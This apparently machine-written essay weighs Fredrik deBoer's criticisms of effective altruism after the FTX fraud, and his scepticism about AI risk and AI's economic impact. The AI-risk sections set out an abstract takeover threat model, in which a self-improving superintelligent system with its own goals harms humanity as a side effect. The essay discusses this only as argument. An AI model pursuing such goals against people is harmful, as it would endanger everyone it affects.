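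DeBoer answered this in the comments on his later essay, saying that the "weirdos" will steer the movement however its money is divided now. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate that global health still gets the largest share of the money counts against the idea that odd causes have already crowded out the dull ones. But the estimate dates from 2023 and doesn't show who sets the movement's direction. A comment by Eli Lifland, a friendly critic, gives deBoer some support on that point. When Pablo (2023) shared *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on the EA Forum, Lifland replied that, judging by surveys, most leaders and highly engaged members probably rank longtermist causes first.

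Lifland was discussing Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), which credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives. The Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, estimates that it has prevented 185,000 deaths. Alexander adds Malaria Consortium, which receives about $100 million a year from effective altruists. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per death prevented, that comes to 20,000 lives a year for several years. He rounds the total to 200,000. He says the movement's charities now save about 50,000 people a year, more than would be saved by ending American deaths from guns, AIDS and melanoma and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11.

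At the same price, the £9 million lost on Wytham Abbey would have prevented about 2,400 deaths, and the money for a $10 million book campaign about 2,000. DeBoer is entitled to mention numbers that large, but each is roughly 1% of Alexander's total.

Alexander's tally weakens the shell-game argument more than it weakens the account of fame and grift. He estimates that GiveWell supplies about $90 million of the Against Malaria Foundation's $100 million annual revenue, which makes it hard to believe that the nets would have been distributed anyway. But saving lives doesn't prove that a movement is safe from fraudsters, and Lifland points out more broadly that a list of good deeds cannot establish a net benefit. Alexander also goes too far when he doubts that FTX and the movement's other failures cancel out the good of saving even one life, since few people would accept the theft of $8 billion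 from customers in exchange for one life.

Bentham's Bulldog compares the case to a fraudster who steals to give to the Red Cross, which praises him before it learns of the theft. On this argument, nobody would hold the theft against the Red Cross, and it would still make sense to send it your next donation, even if the theft did more harm than the charity did good. The analogy works well against anyone who concludes that people should stop buying malaria nets, but less well against deBoer, who wants the nets and objects to how the movement recruits. Unlike effective altruism, the Red Cross doesn't advise students to get rich so they can donate to it, or feature those who succeed on podcasts.

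### What the movement knew, and what it changed

Dylan Matthews, the Vox journalist deBoer had teased, came close to deBoer's diagnosis within five weeks of the bankruptcy. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Matthews (2022) blamed the movement's "deeply immature and myopic" culture, rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He said this culture had enabled Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda. DeBoer had used the word "immature" in August. But Matthews also blamed philosophical errors, and he wanted the movement to copy the practices of more mature philanthropic institutions, whereas deBoer came to want it gone.

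The history of warnings fits Matthews's version better. Alameda's early staff were effective altruists, and in April 2018 its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and several others quit, partly over risk management and business ethics. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that people had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. MacAskill nevertheless vouched for him to Elon Musk in 2022 as a possible partner in buying Twitter. If the movement had mainly recruited self-dealers, a group of them would be unlikely to quit over ethics. The failure came later, when Bankman-Fried was rich and famous and people who doubted him kept quiet.

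Oliver Habryka, who built the movement's forum software, gives an example in the thread *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*. When 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried as remarkably frugal, Habryka knew that he lived in one of the most expensive apartments in the Bahamas and had a private jet. He drafted a message to the interviewer but decided it was too angry and never sent it. He doubts that sending it would have prevented the disaster, but thinks it might have made people harder to dupe. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher in the field, complained openly before the collapse. The New Republic quotes her objection that everyone now had to listen to Bankman-Fried's three-hour podcasts "because he's the one with all the money". DeBoer's theory of celebrity works best as an explanation of why people deferred to Bankman-Fried once he was in the movement.

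Most of the changes since then concern governance. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, closed its own inquiry in May 2024. It found weaknesses in how Effective Ventures was run, but also found that the trustees had tried to correct them promptly. Effective Ventures expects to close in 2026 or later. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy's staff began to give much more weight to how a grant would look. But after Bankman-Fried was sentenced, a member of the movement complained that nobody had reviewed more broadly how the movement might have contributed to the crime. Habryka has since stopped posting on the forum and says there is "no leadership or accountability" in place to fix the harm he thinks the movement does. None of these reforms addresses deBoer's complaint about whom the movement attracts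 and admires.

### One fraud is a small sample

To show that effective altruism produces more fraud than comparable movements, someone would have to compare its rate of serious fraud, per person or per dollar involved, with the rates in, say, evangelical churches, political parties or other donors' networks. Nobody in this argument has done so. Effective altruism has had one major case in about a decade, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such frauds occur at random and at a steady average rate, one case in ten years is statistically compatible with anything from one every 400 years to more than one every two years. Critics also picked out this movement because of the fraud, which biases the comparison.

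Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, but he also ran a lightly regulated cryptocurrency exchange, so a fair test would compare him with other people who did. If founders of exchanges commit fraud at about the same rate whatever their views on charity, then crypto explains the crime and effective altruism explains only what he said he would do with the profits. The movement did make him look trustworthy, though, and that kind of reputation can help a fraudster, whatever its source. A profile published by Sequoia Capital, one of FTX's investors, named "ethical behavior" as the company's competitive advantage.

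DeBoer's mechanism would be easier to test than the overall rate of misconduct. If he is right, misconduct should be concentrated among the movement's celebrities and rare among people who run deworming programmes. Fame-seekers should also have lost interest after 2022, when the effective altruist label lost its prestige. The continued growth of the 10% pledge suggests that many people join for reasons other than fame, although a famous podcaster's endorsement brought in 1,200 of them.

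## How the criticism extends to AI risk

DeBoer also objects to the movement's priorities. In his 2023 essay, he describes longtermism as valuing future lives over present ones in theory, and in practice as "a fixation on the potential dangers of apocalyptic artificial intelligence". He thinks this neglects people who need help now. He complains that some effective altruists moved on from mosquito nets to debating Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who failed to help create it. He considers that debate a waste of time. In the comment telling supporters to leave the movement, he called it "repugnant" to put extinction risk ahead of present poverty.

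Bentham's Bulldog replied that deBoer has no argument against longtermism and ignores the scholarship defending it. This criticism is fair, since deBoer mocks the view without explaining why future people should count for less. Bentham's Bulldog adds that it would have been bad if people in the third century had wiped out humanity for some temporary benefit. He points out that people don't have to be longtermists to want to prevent extinction, because a nuclear war, a plague or an AI catastrophe would kill people alive now.

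That last point weakens the contrast between present need and future risk. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction would save 8,000 living people on average. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, malaria charities would need about $40 million to save as many. A project that achieved the cut for less would save more living people per dollar, even without counting future people. The comparison depends on the estimate of the risk, so the disagreement is about whether the danger is real, which deBoer discusses mainly in his posts on AI.

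### Four steps to doom

DeBoer thinks AI will matter much less than most people believe, and he complains in *No, I Mean It* that journalists confuse this scepticism with pessimism. He calls both those who expect AI to kill everyone and those who expect it to end death "maximalists", and he thinks they share the same emotional impulses.

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer attacks the idea of the singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself rapidly and far surpasses human intelligence. He says that disaster requires a huge, sudden development in AI that does four things:

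1. It makes self-improvement possible.
2. It leads to superintelligence.
3. It gives the systems intentions.
4. It makes the superintelligence want to destroy humanity.

DeBoer calls every part of the argument about AI risk speculative. He also says nobody has defined the singularity precisely enough to tell when one is happening, so no prediction about it can be proven wrong.

The scenario requires all four steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. At 10% each, it would be one in 10,000. But a one in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 800,000 deaths on average, so showing that each step is doubtful doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

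The fourth step also assumes more than is necessary for AI to be dangerous. A very capable system with some other goal might harm people because they were in its way, much as builders destroy anthills without hating ants. And self-improvement could produce something people can't control even if it is gradual or relies on human help.

The complaint about definitions is partly fair, since people use the word "singularity" loosely. But the economist Robin Hanson defines it as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, which economists could recognise in output figures. Alexander uses this definition in his reply to deBoer's other main argument, about probability.

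### How special is the present?

In 2024 deBoer proposed the "Temporal Copernican Principle," named after the principle in cosmology that humans do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. He says we should likewise presume that we don't live in an especially important period of history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he assumes they will last another 50,000. A long life of 100 years is 0.033% of that total, or one part in 3,000. DeBoer gives the share as .33%, which is ten times too high and understates his case. He asks why anyone would expect the most important period to fall within such a short span, especially when people are psychologically inclined to exaggerate the importance of their own time.

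Alexander answered in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* with two events from deBoer's lifetime. One was the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American missile attack as real. Alexander thinks this was probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself. The other is present-day climate change, though he admits that a larger shift happened over several thousand years about 130,000 years ago. Both events were more likely in an industrial century than in a Stone Age one.

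He then distinguishes three ways in which events might be spread through history.

| Events fall evenly over | Example | Chance that it falls in the present |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.033% for a 100-year life |
| People ever born | The greatest playwright | 7%, the share alive today |
| Technological progress | The most important invention so far | About 15% for deBoer's life to date |

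DeBoer's calculation works for asteroids. But inventions depend on people and on earlier inventions, so Alexander thinks the last row is the right one to use for nuclear weapons, global warming or the singularity.

Alexander's calculation of the 15% starts with world output, which has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born. Two-thirds of all the growth in history has therefore happened in one lifetime. But this exaggerates recent progress, because raising a farm's yield from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more grain than raising it from 10 to 100 and matters far less. If equal percentage gains count equally, about 20% of the progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. DeBoer had objected that growth slowed around 1970, so Alexander repeats the calculation with total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, and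 gets about 15%.

A change on Hanson's scale has happened twice before. Alexander doubles 15% to get a prior (a probability before looking at specific evidence) of about 30% that another will happen in our lifetime. This estimate is rough because two events are too few to fix a rate. By the usual statistical standard, they are compatible with anything from about 4% to 66% for a lifetime with that much progress. The estimate also assumes that progress will continue at a similar pace. But even 4% is over 100 times deBoer's figure.

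Alexander is much less sure about the apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, so being among them would be no stranger than being born in North America. He acknowledges that this doesn't mean there is a 7% chance that the world will end, because it could last millions of years and hold trillions more people, and he doesn't know how to account for this in the calculation.

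DeBoer and Alexander both accept that evidence can override the prior. DeBoer says a special time is possible but would need "extraordinary evidence". Alexander's example is a baby who has a 0.05% prior chance of being born in Los Angeles but can disregard that number after seeing the Hollywood sign through the window. The prior still determines how strong the evidence must be. To raise the probability that the present is special from one in 3,000 to one in two, we would need evidence 3,000 times as likely if the present is special as if it isn't. Starting from 30%, we would need evidence a little over twice as likely.

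### The evidence deBoer asked for

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, from August 2025, deBoer says believers in an AI revolution could persuade him by pointing to visible changes instead of predicting them. As an example, he recalls that a person on a hilltop at night could see that electricity had reached the town below. He repeated the demand early in 2026 in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, where he refused to hear any more that year about what AI was going to do and wanted proof of what it was already doing.

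He also argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot reason, because they only predict likely text from statistical patterns. He says this is true whatever the models can do, yet he cites ChatGPT's loss at chess to a 1978 games console as evidence. If failing at chess is evidence that a system can't reason, then succeeding at hard reasoning tasks must be evidence that it can. By late 2026, AI models had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. This refutes deBoer's claim that they "cannot reason robustly", though it doesn't show that they are conscious or think as people do.

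His expectations about software have also held up poorly. He described a scenario that he considered plausible but admitted was chancy. In it, AI disappointed everyone and code assistants were "limited to editing and refactoring rather than full-code generation". Less than a year later, Jarred Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

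Translation is perhaps the easiest kind of large project, because there is an original to follow. In October, Willison described a stranger project, in which a programmer gave Claude Opus 5.5 an article and asked whether the same technique could reproduce the chips of a 1980s Nintendo console inside a language model. He then told it to build this for fun. People can now play *Super Mario Bros.* on the result, though very slowly. Claude apparently found a 15-year-old set of tests for the console's processor and used them to check its work.

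Those tests bear on deBoer's better objection, that models sometimes invent things, so people have to check everything they produce. A computer can do much of that checking in software and mathematics, but usually not for a legal brief or a medical decision, where his worry still has force. But AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. People still direct the work, so this isn't the runaway process deBoer describes, but the first of his four steps looks much less speculative than it did.

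DeBoer would probably say that none of this has changed ordinary life. In *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, from January 2025, he asks readers to compare a fashionable technology with toilets and taps. He later challenged journalists to live for a month without language models, then a month without plumbing, and report which was harder. Nearly everyone would miss the plumbing more. AI is hard to dismiss as a fad because more than a billion people use it, but wide use doesn't make it as necessary as clean water.

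The economic figures are similarly modest. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. DeBoer was cautious about reading much into the increase, and one good year can have many causes. If the faster rate lasted for ten years, an hour's work would produce about 14% more than at the old rate, a large gain but not a visibly dramatic one.

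The test counts against people who say that AI has already done more for humanity than electricity, but it is weak as a forecast. A reader pointed out that the car didn't look transformative in 1880 either. DeBoer says that cars had transformed America within a quarter-century of reaching the mass market. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the same period for language models would end in about 2047.

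The test is an even poorer measure of danger. If every nuclear weapon vanished tonight, nobody's life would be harder tomorrow, yet those weapons could kill most people alive. DeBoer seems to accept this elsewhere, since his list of truly important technologies includes the ability to make viruses that could kill a large share of humanity.

### The $5,000 wager

In February 2026, deBoer tried to settle the matter by offering to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, lists his 17 conditions on its page *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and total output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its starting level. DeBoer would lose if any one condition failed.

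Alexander declined those terms. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, his median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was in the early 2030s. He thought it might take a few more years to have such large effects, and offered to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer told his interviewer that this was typical of AI believers, who make an extravagant claim and retreat to a safer one when challenged. However, he attributed the extravagant claim, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years, to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rather than to Alexander. Alexander's link to *AI 2027*, a scenario with a much faster timetable, better supported deBoer's criticism. As of 18 February the two had not agreed on a bet.

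The terms would not have separated the two sides well. Productivity could grow by 6% a year, more than four times its recent average, and deBoer would still win. But he would lose if any single occupational category lost half its jobs, and he didn't say how broad a category had to be. The LessWrong user zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, took deBoer's side on every condition except that one, since a small occupation could shrink by half without any revolution. In a comment evidently his, deBoer said he had struggled to find thresholds that an ordinary disaster wouldn't breach. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

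Manifold's users put deBoer's chance of winning at about 61%. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, also put it at about 60%, provided deBoer did not lose on the occupational clause. But Kling expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years. A deBoer win in 2029 would therefore match what some believers in transformative AI expect.

Other believers have since accepted a definite test. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager from August that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill put $10,000 on the fast-growth side, which staked a total of $60,000 against $240,000. His side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%. This answers deBoer's suspicion that such people won't stand behind their predictions, at least in MacAskill's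 case. But neither bet tests the fear of extinction, since AI could make everyone rich without killing anyone, and nobody would be alive to collect if humanity went extinct.

### Motives, reasons and FTX

DeBoer argues that people believe in an AI revolution because they want to escape their lives. They are tired of commuting, student loans and pointless meetings, and they are afraid of death. He says they also find it hard not to see their own time as the most important in history, simply because they live in it. He compares them with earlier believers in the end of the world, and says that chores such as taking out the trash will remain.

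A reply on the forum The Motte, in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025), calls this Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why someone holds a belief before showing that it is mistaken. The writer gives the example of a man who says he has €2,000 in the bank. A listener may suspect that he is embarrassed about his spending, but would have to check with the bank to know the balance. The writer agrees with deBoer that much of the talk about AI is hype, and grants that deBoer also offers real evidence. But even if every believer were afraid of dying, we couldn't learn from that what AI will do.

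The explanation also fits some believers better than others. A wish to escape old age could easily lead someone to expect a machine that cures it, but it is less clear why that wish would lead someone to expect a machine that kills everyone. DeBoer might answer that even a catastrophe makes its witnesses important. One of his readers applied the same kind of explanation to him, and wondered whether he had an urge to believe that the present was nothing special.

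DeBoer's politics don't explain his doubts either, since other writers on the left disagree with him. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, David Futrelle (2026) argued that recent reports of AI's destructive power justified fear and aggressive regulation.

DeBoer's AI posts share with his criticism of effective altruism a suspicion of people who need to feel special. In August 2022, he compared effective altruists to a man showing off at a party. In 2023, he remarked on their self-image as world-historical figures, and in 2024 he suggested that people think their times are important because they want to be important themselves. The arguments in the AI posts have little to do with FTX. Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on how many people have ever lived or whether a model can prove a theorem, and most of the people deBoer attacks in these posts are journalists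 and technology executives who had no part in the scandal.

The collapse of FTX may have strengthened that suspicion, because Bankman-Fried said he was saving the world while he was stealing from his customers. DeBoer doesn't say that it did. His tone towards AI believers is somewhat kinder. By 2025 he was saying that everyone, himself included, is prone to this mistake, and in 2026 he described the columnist Ross Douthat's hopes for AI as a form of longing.
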